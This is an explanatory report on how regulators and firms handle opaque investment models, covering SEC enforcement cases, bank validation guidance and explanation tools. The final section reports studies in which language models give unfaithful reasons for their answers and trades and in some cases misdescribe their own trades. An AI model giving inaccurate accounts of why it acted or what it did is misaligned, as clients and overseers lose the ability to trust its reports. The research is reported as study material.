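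Hedgeweek's *Ex-Two Sigma quant charged with model manipulation in $170m fraud case* reports that Wu denies wrongdoing and blames the losses on weak oversight and disputes at the top of the firm. The SEC had already found weak oversight, so that part of his account is probably right. Weak oversight would explain how he was able to make the changes, but it would not show that anyone had authorised them.

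### Was opacity ever the offence?

| | AXA Rosenberg | Aegon and Transamerica | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | A missing unit conversion removed most of the weight on common factor risk | Untested models contained more than 50 errors | Open access let a modeller alter 14 released models |
| Who knew | Rosenberg and a few researchers from June 2009, the chief executive from November | Auditors and risk staff knew in 2011 that the models were unvalidated; Aegon found serious errors in 2013 | Staff knew of the weak controls by 2019 and noticed odd correlations in 2023 |
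| What stayed hidden | The error, from clients until April 2010 | The errors, the end of the model's use and the analyst's role | The changes, which the modeller allegedly hid from the firm |
| Main legal grounds | Misleading statements, breach of fiduciary duty, inadequate written procedures | The same, plus misleading advertising and withholding information from fund boards | Breach of fiduciary duty, inadequate written procedures, failure to supervise |

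The SEC penalised these firms for what they told clients, for how they tested or protected their models, and for doing too little once someone had found a problem. It did not penalise any of them for being unable to explain a trade. The faults were easy to explain, and the employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error could describe it in a sentence.

The SEC has also not treated losing money with a bad model as an offence in itself. Pittman points out that it apparently took no action against Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund whose models failed in 1998, or against most of the managers whose strategies failed in the financial crisis. A firm that tests an unexplained strategy, describes it honestly and then loses a lot of money would have done nothing like what AXA Rosenberg or Aegon did.

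Opacity did delay the discovery of errors, but firms created most of it themselves. At AXA Rosenberg, only Rosenberg and a small circle of trusted researchers could see all of the code. Larcker and Tayan write that the firm was also moving its software into Eiffel, a programming language so obscure that the parent company's auditors could not check the work properly. The error lasted 26 months before anyone found it. Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's head of enforcement, complained that quantitative managers often isolate their models from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets.

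Only one analyst at Aegon understood the models, and the firm's auditors noted that it could not maintain some of them if the analyst was unavailable. Secrecy was a small part of the problem, since anyone who added up the allocations could see that they did not total 100%.

Two Sigma's staff did not need to know why any model chose a particular share to notice that Wu's models resembled others too closely. The AXA Rosenberg employee found his error in a similar way, by comparing the results of two versions of a model. Both methods would work on Pellworth's 2,000 trees.

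But AXA Rosenberg's clients and staff knew that its portfolios should not be so heavily exposed to a few industries, so the exposure was a reason to look for a mistake. At Pellworth, a portfolio full of clothing companies might not raise the same suspicion, because nobody expects the purchases chosen by its trees to make sense.

An unexplained strategy also makes it harder to decide what counts as an error. Suppose somebody at Pellworth swapped the labels on two columns of data years ago, so the trees learned from unpaid bills when the researchers thought they were using prepaid expenses. The labels are still swapped in today's data, and the forecasts are good. This would plainly be a mistake at a firm that had chosen prepaid expenses for a reason, but Pellworth never had one, and the trees work as well as its tests showed. Pellworth should still correct its records, and tell clients if it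 has described the inputs to them, but it would be hard to argue that the trees failed to do what it intended.

The existing grounds for enforcement work best when the SEC can compare what a model did with what its manager intended or promised. They are weaker when the manager promises little and has no view about how the model should behave. The rule on written procedures partly fills this gap, because it applies to the manager's testing and controls regardless of what the model is meant to do.

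### How much law a settlement makes

Cadwalader's *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011) advised that the AXA Rosenberg order "strongly suggests" that any registered adviser relying on models needs written procedures to identify and reduce the models' risks. Pittman reported that many in the industry instead read the order as making managers strictly liable for programming errors.

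The Aegon and Two Sigma cases fit Cadwalader's reading better. In both, the SEC again cited the firm's inadequate procedures and could point to warnings that the firm had received but not acted on in time. None of the three cases involved a firm that had tested its code carefully, found an error, fixed it quickly and told its clients. The SEC might well leave such a firm alone, but these settlements don't show that it would.

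A settlement is weak evidence of what the law requires. The SEC writes the findings, the firm neither admits nor denies them, and the findings do not bind anyone else. A firm may also settle a case it could have won, because a long public fight with its regulator would drive away clients. AXA Rosenberg lost most of its assets under management even though it settled.

Cases the SEC chooses not to bring are also hard to interpret, because it may decline for reasons unrelated to how much error it will tolerate. In 2010 it reported that staff at the rating agency Moody's had found a coding error that distorted some ratings and had not disclosed it. Pittman recounts that the SEC called the conduct deceptive but took no action because it had happened in Europe.

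A firm that contests SEC charges now has a somewhat better chance of getting a ruling. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC cannot use its in-house judges to seek civil penalties for securities fraud, as Paul, Weiss' *SEC Enforcement 2024 Year in Review* explains. The SEC must bring such a case in federal court if the firm contests it, though Two Sigma still chose to settle.

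The SEC's lawsuit against Wu is in federal court in New York, so a judge could eventually rule on how fraud law applies to someone who tampers with a model. But because the dispute is about whether an employee deceived his firm, a ruling would not settle how well a manager has to test a model, or whether anyone at the firm has to understand it.

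## How do banks validate a model they cannot fully explain?

American bank regulators have described how a firm should check its models in much more detail than the SEC has. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a shorter document, SR 26-2.

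Both documents are for banks, and neither binds an independent asset manager such as Pellworth. But both directly address what a firm can check when it cannot explain a model's output, a question the SEC has left open.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Both documents describe validation, which checks whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. Both rely on effective challenge, which means critical review by experts who are competent, independent and have enough standing to force changes. They differ in how much they require of a bank.

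| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories; simple arithmetic and rule-based software without such theories are excluded |
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence; people with no stake in the result should generally do the validation | Depends on expertise, independence and standing; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
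| Conceptual soundness | Published research and sound industry practice should generally support the design | Evaluating the theory may be important for some models; other checks may be more practical for others |
| Outcomes analysis (comparing outputs with what later happened) | Banks should use a range of tests, including one on a period not used in development | The approach depends on the model's objectives, method and data |
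| Monitoring | Banks should check data, code changes and staff overrides, and review each model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model's nature and importance |
| Inventory | Banks should keep a firm-wide list with each model's purpose, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates | Keeping one is common practice; an effective one has enough information to understand the risks |
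| Vendor models | The vendor should supply evidence of development and testing; the bank should plan for losing the vendor | The bank may not receive the code or data, but sound practice is still to understand, validate and monitor the model |

The agencies told banks in 2011 what they "should" do on almost every page. In 2026 they mostly described what sound practice "involves".

SR 26-2 also relaxed the timing of validation. Under SR 11-7, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model before using it was supposed to fix them first, or use the model only under very tight constraints until it had. SR 26-2 still expects validation to come first in general, but accepts that a bank with an "urgent business need" may use a model before then, with more attention to its limits. Aegon's managers, who launched a fund before anyone had validated its model, might have claimed such a need, though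 the launch does not seem to have been urgent.

Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, warns that the narrower definition of a model may exclude k-means clustering, a common machine-learning technique that sorts customers into groups. Pellworth's 2,000 decision trees would still count, because the Federal Reserve states that the principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. But a bank could argue that Pellworth's other unexplained signal, the change in prepaid expenses divided by unpaid bills, is simple arithmetic and so not a model. That would be a poor reason to skip validation, because the ratio is risky due to how it was chosen. A computer picked it out of thousands, and a validator would want to know how many others the computer had tried.

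### What can stand in for a theory

In 2011 the agencies wanted validators to judge a model's design partly by whether published research supported it. This didn't rule out machine learning, since a bank could cite a large literature on decision trees. But that literature supports the technique in general and doesn't explain why these particular trees give a shoemaker a high score.

SR 26-2 addresses this in one sentence, which says that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be less practical for some models than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Interpretability measures estimate how much each input contributed to a model's forecasts. Benchmarking compares the model with another model or with outside data.

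SR 11-7 had already recognised that a bank might not see the code of a model it bought from a vendor, and might have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the output moves when the inputs change slightly. In effect, the agencies now let banks treat their own opaque models in a somewhat similar way.

A benchmark shows only whether another model gives similar answers. Unlike a theory, it can't indicate when a signal will stop working. Both models may also have learned from the same faulty data. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

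### How deep the review goes

The depth of a review under SR 26-2 depends on a model's inherent risk, exposure and purpose. Inherent risk comes from factors such as complexity, weak data and the number of assumptions. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by portfolio size, for example. Exposure and purpose together determine how material the model is.

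Suppose that Tarnbrook, an invented bank with $80 billion in assets, buys Pellworth. It could use the trees to choose which companies its analysts read about, or to invest $600 million of clients' money. The inherent risk is high either way, since nobody can follow 12,000 yes-or-no tests. But for the reading list, Tarnbrook might decide that the model is immaterial, record it, and watch for anyone using it for something bigger. Using it to invest the $600 million would require a full review.

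SR 26-2 defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, but in asset management most of those fall on the client. If the trees lose 10% of the $600 million, the clients lose $60 million. At a fee of 0.5% a year, Tarnbrook's annual income falls by only $300,000. A bank that looked only at its own accounts would review the trees much too lightly. Measuring exposure by the size of the portfolio avoids this and better fits a manager's duty to its clients.

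### Taking the trees through validation

Tarnbrook gives the full review to a validator in its risk department, who didn't build the trees and earns no bonus from them. Neither guidance document sets pass marks for a stock-picking model, so the bank has to choose its own. All the figures here are invented.

She starts with a statement of purpose. The trees rank 500 American companies by expected return over the next month, for a portfolio of fifty shares with no more than 30% in small companies. This purpose determines what she tests, and a colleague who wants to use the trees on European companies will need another review.

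Next she checks whether the data used for each simulated trade was public at the time. The shoemaker published its December accounts in March, but suppose Pellworth's database files them under 31 December. The simulated trades in January would then use figures that nobody outside the company had seen. She moves every figure to its publication date, retrains the trees and tests them again. If their advantage over the average company fell from 0.36% a month to 0.05%, she would reject the model, because most of the original advantage would have depended on unpublished figures.

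She then asks a programmer to write a second version of the forecasting code from the documentation alone. Given the same trees and data, both versions should produce the same forecasts. She would stop the model if the forecasts differed without explanation, or if the database let staff alter the trees without approval. Comparing two versions would have had a good chance of catching AXA Rosenberg's missing unit conversion, because the error would have gone unnoticed only if both programmers had made it.

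A validator would normally examine the theory at this point, but Pellworth doesn't have one, so she looks at the interpretability measures instead. They might show that one of the most influential inputs is the identification number the data supplier gives each company. Such a number can't affect a share price, so the trees would probably have memorised which companies did well in the past, and she would send the model back.

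As a benchmark, she builds a linear model from ten well-known signals and runs both models on the latest 60 months of data, which Pellworth's developers had never seen. Before costs, the shares the trees rank highest beat the average company by 0.36% a month, and the linear model's beat it by 0.22%. But the trees replace 60% of their portfolio every month, and the linear model only 20%. If replacing one share with another costs 0.20%, trading costs are 0.12% a month for the trees and 0.04% for the linear model, which reduces their leads over the average company to 0.24% and 0.18%. If the trees' lead before costs had been only 0.30%, the two models would have tied, and Tarnbrook would have had no good reason to use the one it couldn't explain.

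She also changes each company's accounting figures by 1%, about the size of a minor correction, and finds that six of the top fifty shares change. She accepts that result. She would not have approved the model if 25 had changed, because half the portfolio would then have depended on trivial corrections.

The trees' advantage on unseen data could easily be luck. The monthly gap between the trees' portfolio and the average company has a standard deviation of 1.2%. Over 60 months, the standard error of the average gap is 1.2 / √60, or about 0.155%, so an average advantage of 0.24% a month has a t-statistic of only about 1.5.

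She can learn more by testing how well the trees rank all 500 companies, since the portfolio uses only fifty of them. SR 11-7 mentions this kind of test and warns that any single test has weaknesses. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averages 0.03, with a monthly standard deviation of 0.08, which gives a t-statistic of about 2.9. If the correlation had been zero, or if a single year had accounted for all of it, she would have rejected the model.

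(Banks use the word "back-testing" more strictly than many fund managers do. In SR 11-7 it means comparing forecasts with outcomes from a period that nobody used to develop the model. A simulation over the years that trained the trees would not qualify.)

The validator recommends starting with $60 million instead of $600 million, keeping the cap on small companies and adding a cap on each industry. Her advice counts as effective challenge only if she has the authority to enforce it. It does not count if the head of Tarnbrook's investment business can overrule her because a client is waiting.

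Tarnbrook monitors the trees once they are trading. It expects them to beat the average company by about 2.9% over a year, with a standard deviation of about 4.2%. It will suspend them if they fall two standard deviations short of that, lagging the average company by more than about 5.4%. Assuming normal distributions, trees that still work would fail this test in about 2% of years, but trees that had lost their entire advantage would fail in only about 10%, so Tarnbrook could go on using a worthless model for a long time.

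A tighter limit would catch worthless trees sooner but suspend good ones more often. The validator therefore also watches the ranking test, the quality of the incoming data, and how much trading the trees generate. She records each time a portfolio manager overrides the trees, as SR 11-7 recommended. If the overrides usually improve returns, the managers know something the trees don't capture, and the model probably needs rebuilding.

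Pellworth retrains its trees every month, and a full review each time would be impractical. SR 11-7 suggests comparing the forecasts of the old and new versions with actual results. Tarnbrook could do this automatically and require a person's approval whenever the new trees, run on the same day's data, replace more than, say, fifteen of the top fifty shares. Without these checks, a year of small changes might leave the bank using a model that nobody had validated.

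### The AI that the guidance leaves out

Tarnbrook could follow SR 26-2 for the trees because they only produce forecasts. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal. If Tarnbrook replaced the trees with a language model that read the news and placed its own orders, the guidance wouldn't cover the new system, even though it would be harder to explain. The agencies excluded these systems because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

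*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, published in American Banker, accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. It raises particular concern about networks of agents, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose one of Tarnbrook's agents misreads a news story about a factory fire, another turns the story into a forecast, and a third sells the shares. The third agent may have done what its developers intended, so validating it alone would not reveal the problem. SR 26-2 does discuss risks from models that depend on each other, which would be a useful starting point for agents too.

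Examiners kept asking about the excluded systems. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were regularly asking about AI in their routine examinations, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites Reuters. The examiners were mainly gathering facts and did not require particular practices. The Daily Record (2026) reported that they asked about human oversight, "kill switches" and who had authority to intervene, and banks' plans for leaving an AI vendor after a safety breach. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

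On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title follows an executive order that renamed AI in federal documents. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted uses to cybersecurity, and is mostly relevant to generative and agentic AI. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By that reasoning, Tarnbrook should be more concerned with how much its trading agent can buy before someone stops it than with how sophisticated the agent is.

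Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may use to classify a system, along with how autonomous it is and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The framework also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene.

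For trades nobody can explain, a person who watches total exposure and can halt trading may well protect clients better than one who has to approve each order. Someone who has to approve 300 orders a day, with no reasons given for any of them, will probably end up approving nearly all of them. Man Group's approach, in which a person examines only the unusual trades, falls between the two.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for public comment "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. They do not appear to have issued that request by early December. The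 comment period they extended in November was for a separate proposal on banks' dealings with outside suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

### Do asset managers copy the banks?

A bank that manages money for clients has good reason to apply the guidance to its investment models, because SR 11-7 listed managing client assets among the uses it covered. An independent manager is free to ignore the guidance, because the SEC has not told advisers to adopt it.

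There is little public evidence on how many investment firms follow the banks' approach anyway, and much of it comes from cases against firms. Aegon's internal auditors expected something like the banks' system when they objected to its unvalidated models, and Two Sigma reviewed its models before release. Man Group, which has no such case against it, gave its machine-learning system a long, cautious trial similar to what the Federal Reserve's guidance for banks recommends, but careful engineers would do most of that without the guidance.

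Small managers would have trouble following the guidance even if they wanted to. If Pellworth has eight employees and all of them worked on the trees, nobody at the firm can independently challenge their work. It could hire an outside validator, which SR 11-7 allowed as long as someone inside the firm could understand and evaluate the results. Standard Signal lists a team of one, so the same person would have to build the model and decide whether to accept the validator's criticism.

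### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian bank regulators address opaque models more directly. The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for model risk management as a whole. When a bank grades a model's complexity, it may consider how interpretable and explainable the model is, so opacity can lead to a deeper review.

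Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, and unlike the main American guidance, it does not exclude generative and agentic systems. Tarnbrook's trading agent would therefore count as a model in Canada but fall outside the main guidance in the United States. Neither regime would apply to Pellworth, because it is an independent manager.

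### Flexible principles or enforceable rules?

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not receive supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. According to a footnote, however, supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

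Supporters of this approach argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date and would impose the same work on very different models. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in a May 2026 speech that AI is changing so quickly that guidance has to be adaptable. There is also some evidence that people treated the old principles as fixed rules. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

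Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, writes that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks of systems the guidance leaves out.

Critics reply that an examiner needs to be able to object before a model causes a loss. If an examiner finds that nobody independent has checked Tarnbrook's trees, she can't criticise the bank just for departing from SR 26-2. She has to show that the omission is unsafe or unsound, which is harder while the trees are making money. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner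 Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI.

The legal change in 2026 was smaller than this dispute suggests. The footnote in SR 26-2 cites regulations from 2021 that already stopped examiners from criticising a bank simply for not complying with guidance. The *American Banker* article cites a 2019 decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, as a sign that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory weight. That decision, *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, found that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. It did not decide whether an examiner could penalise a bank for ignoring the guidance.

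The supporters are right that regulation should not prescribe methods to every bank, such as comparing its trees with a linear model built from ten signals. The critics have a stronger case on a few basic steps that hardly depend on the technology, such as having someone independent check a model before use and recording who changes it afterwards. All three of the SEC's main cases involved a failure at one of these steps. A regulator could make both compulsory for banks and asset managers, and Pellworth could comply without knowing why its trees selected the shoemaker.

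## Can explanation tools supply the missing reasons?

Pellworth's trees have no theory behind them, so Tarnbrook's validator had to rely on interpretability measures, which software can calculate for almost any model. The usual kind divides a forecast among the inputs, so Pellworth could tell the trustees that sales growth contributed 0.12 percentage points of the shoemaker's 0.40% forecast and the recent share price another 0.07. These figures describe the model's arithmetic, although they sound like a reason for buying the shares.

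### Sharing out a forecast

Many of these tools use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way for the members of a group to divide what they earn together. In a model, the inputs are the members and the forecast is what they earn. An input's Shapley value, as *shapr* (2025) explains, is its contribution to the forecast, averaged over every combination of the other inputs being known or unknown. For input i out of n inputs, it is

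φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every possible group S of inputs other than i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is how far the forecast moves from its average when the model has only those inputs. The last bracket is what i adds to the group, and the fraction weights it by the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are placed in random order.

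Suppose Pellworth builds a small model with two inputs, value and momentum, and measures its forecasts in hundredths of a percent. For the shoemaker, value alone adds 2 to the forecast, momentum alone adds 4, and both together add 10. If value is included first, it adds 2. If it is included after momentum, it raises the forecast from 4 to 10, adding 6, so its average contribution is 4. Momentum adds 4 if it is included first and 8 if it is included second, so its average is 6.

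The credits of 4 and 6 correctly add up to 10, but the two inputs separately account for only 6 of that. The other 4 comes from their interaction, because the model adds extra for shares that are both cheap and rising. The formula splits that 4 equally between the inputs, so the credits don't show the interaction.

This matters when an input changes. A model in which value always adds 4 and momentum always adds 6 would produce the same credits. But if the shoemaker's momentum disappeared, that model's forecast would fall by 6 and Pellworth's by 8. Some software also reports interactions between pairs of inputs, but the 300 inputs in Pellworth's trees form 44,850 pairs.

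Shapley values have a good claim to be the fair way to divide the credit. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method has all four of their defining properties. The credits add up to the difference between a forecast and the average forecast, inputs that contribute equally get equal credit, an irrelevant input gets none, and when two models are added together, each input's credit is the sum of its credits in the separate models. The last property is convenient for Pellworth because its forecast is a sum of 2,000 trees.

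However, someone has to decide what it means for an input to be unknown. The "marginal" version fills the gap with values from other companies, whether or not they fit. It might combine the shoemaker's 12% sales growth with the profits of a company whose sales had collapsed, and then use the trees' forecast for a company that could hardly exist. The "conditional" version uses only values that fit with the known ones, but it can give credit to an input the model never uses, just because it tends to move with one the model does use.

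### A simple model around one company

LIME is a common alternative to SHAP, the best-known program for calculating Shapley values. To explain the forecast for the shoemaker, LIME makes perhaps 1,000 slightly altered copies of the company's data, runs the trees on each copy, and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the results. This model, called a local surrogate, imitates the trees for companies very like the shoemaker. Pellworth might learn from it that an extra percentage point of sales growth adds 0.01% to the forecast.

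But the trees' output changes in jumps. Suppose they add 0.10% for any company whose sales grew by more than 7%. If the copies of the shoemaker have sales growth between 10% and 14%, they are all above that threshold, and LIME will show that sales growth makes no difference. If they range from 2% to 22%, LIME will show that it makes a considerable difference. Pellworth chooses the range, so the explanation depends partly on its choice.

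LIME also creates the copies at random, so running it twice can give two different answers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

### Regression on known factors

SHAP and LIME both need access to the model. Factor regression needs only the fund's returns, and it describes the whole strategy instead of a single trade. The analyst fits the equation

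r = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + ε

where r is the fund's monthly return above the risk-free rate and each F is the return on a known factor, such as the market or small companies minus large ones. Each β measures the fund's average exposure to a factor, α is the average return that the factors leave over, and ε is the remaining monthly noise. If Pellworth has a β of 0.4 on small companies, it tends to gain an extra 2% when they beat large ones by 5%.

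That is a useful global explanation, but it averages over time. A fund that favours cheap shares one year and avoids them the next can have a β on value close to zero, even though it was never neutral.

The regression also can't explain α, which is what the client is paying for. If known factors accounted for all of Pellworth's returns, the trustees could probably get the same returns more cheaply from index funds. The more original a model is, the less of its returns the regression explains. In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, standard factors did not fully account for the returns of portfolios built on a neural network's forecasts.

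### What a perfect tool would still leave out

Even if these tools worked perfectly and showed Pellworth that the ratio of prepaid expenses to unpaid bills contributed 0.15% to the shoemaker's forecast, Pellworth still wouldn't know why the ratio should predict returns. The tools describe the model, and the model may be wrong about companies. They assign a contribution to a fluke in the training data in the same way as to a real signal.

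The credit also doesn't show what causes what. If the shoemaker's finance director paid some bills a week late, the ratio would change and so would the forecast, but the company would be no better or worse.

The tools also describe how the model behaves on data similar to past data. If interest rates rose above anything in Pellworth's fifteen years of data, the trees would process them as if they were the highest rates in their training data, and last month's credits would not show this. If rivals discovered a signal and traded on it until it was no longer profitable, the tools would keep crediting that signal at least until Pellworth retrained the trees.

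Explanation tools can sometimes help researchers find a reason, but the researchers have to do much of the work themselves. Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics*, trained a neural network on very frequent trades to predict the next price change and the next order. Shapley values showed that the latest trades mattered most. If the last trade was a purchase that left the price unchanged, the network predicted more buying. If the trade had moved the price, the network predicted that the effect would weaken or reverse.

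Naviglio and Lillo checked this pattern against simple averages from the data and found it there too. They wrote it as a short formula, which beat a linear model and performed about as well as the network. The pattern also fitted what economists already knew about how orders move prices.

This is the most encouraging result for explanation tools because it makes the black box unnecessary. But the network had only two kinds of input, past price changes and past orders, and a huge number of trades to learn from. Pellworth uses 300 inputs and revises its portfolio once a month.

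### When explanations disagree

A manager may get different explanations of the same model from different tools. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The tools' lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

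*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an earlier study of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. In partial defence of the methods, it fairly points out that many of them calculate different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed". A manager can therefore choose among several correct answers, and will be tempted to choose the one that clients will like best.

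Changing the model can change the explanation even when the prediction stays the same. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a linear one on each of 24 datasets, and kept only the cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. In 76.8%, the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs. The average correlation was higher between two tree models (0.68) than between a tree model and a linear one (0.42).

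These figures probably overstate the problem for funds. Two models can give the same yes-or-no answer with very different levels of confidence, so their outputs may not have been very close. Return forecasts are numbers, and if two models forecast nearly the same number for every company, their explanations have less room to differ. Even so, if Pellworth had used a linear model that also ranked the shoemaker near the top, the trustees might well have received a different reason for buying the stock.

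Retraining causes a similar problem. Sales growth and profit growth contain much of the same information, so the trees can use either, and chance may decide which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs that overlap like this can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. With two such inputs, retraining reverses their order half the time. The input ranked most important changed in 68% of 77 public datasets.

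Pellworth retrains its model every month, so its stated reason for owning the shoemaker could change while the shoemaker and the forecast stayed the same. It could reduce this problem by giving a single credit to "growth" instead of separate credits to sales and profits. That explanation would be less detailed but more reliable.

The numbers that explanation tools produce still have to be put into words. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had language models describe how the importance of 30 inputs to a share-picking model had changed over six months. When the main language model had to work out the trends itself, 69.6% of its factual claims matched the evidence, compared with 99.6% when ordinary software did the calculations and comparisons first. Adding examples of similar past periods did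 not make the descriptions more accurate, but human raters found the resulting descriptions more useful.

A firm can therefore fix most of the errors in the write-up fairly cheaply. But the 99.6% figure measures agreement with the Shapley values, so the write-up will repeat any flaws in those values.

### Models that state their own reasons

A language model that trades can write its own explanation, without SHAP. It might read the shoemaker's annual report, buy the shares, and write that sales are growing faster than unsold goods. The trustees can check whether that is true, but it is much harder to check whether it is why the model bought the shares.

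Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons include what influenced its answer by planting something that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave hints to 12 models that write out their reasoning. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate also depended on the grading method. One model scored 81.0% under the main method and 71.9% under another.

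*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined whether models' written steps were necessary to their answers. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. An unnecessary step is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, though the step may still be true, since a model may have several ways to reach the same answer.

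*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that stated reasons are still valuable because they help people predict what a model will do next. Predictive value seems the right test for a fund's explanations, since its clients mainly want to know how it will behave. But in one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, the model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

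Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY ran a similar test on a financial task in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. They invented 100 clients, described each with 18 facts, and had language models match each client to one of 13 financial advisers and name the three facts that had most influenced the choice. They then changed one fact at a time to see whether the choice of adviser changed. In 57.6% of cases, a fact the model had not named mattered more than at least one of the three it had named.

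That test is strict. It compares the strongest of fifteen unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones, and each score comes from only three runs, so luck alone would produce some of these failures. Averaged over all the clients, the facts the models named more often also tended to matter more, with a correlation of 0.90. The stated reasons were therefore a fairly good global explanation of how the models chose advisers, but an unreliable explanation of any one choice.

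More reasoning helped somewhat. The researchers also hid every fact except one to see whether that fact alone produced the same choice. By this measure, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger fact in 76% of cases without reasoning and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the largest test on trading itself, examined whether models gave good reasons for their trades. Thirteen language models each received a million yuan in simulated money to trade ten Chinese shares from March to June 2026, with three decisions a day. People with a background in finance then compared the models' reasons with the material available at the time. Of the 1,070 decision points with trades that they checked, 67% had a gap in the evidence, though that figure includes a few cases they could not settle either way. A model might, for example, justify a purchase by a company's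 rising revenue and ignore heavy losses described in the same document.

Some models also misdescribed their own trades. Qwen3 235B wrote accounts that conflicted with its trading record at a quarter of the points. The researchers found at least one gap of any kind at 73% of the points.

A model could earn high returns without good reasons for its trades. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.8% compared with 1.7% for an equal holding of all ten shares, yet 68% of its trading points had at least one evidence gap. When the researchers replayed the four months without the trades that had evidence gaps, the average return rose by 8.9 percentage points. This suggests that poorly supported trades performed worse, but ten shares over four months is a small sample, and removing one trade changes which trades the account can make later. Several of the models were also about a year old when the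 study appeared, so newer ones may do better.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the stated reasons caused the trades. A model could buy for one reason, then give a better-documented one, and still pass every check. Pellworth would need to test both whether a model's reasons are sound and whether the model used them, since it can give sound reasons that played no part in the trade.

### How supervisors judge the tools

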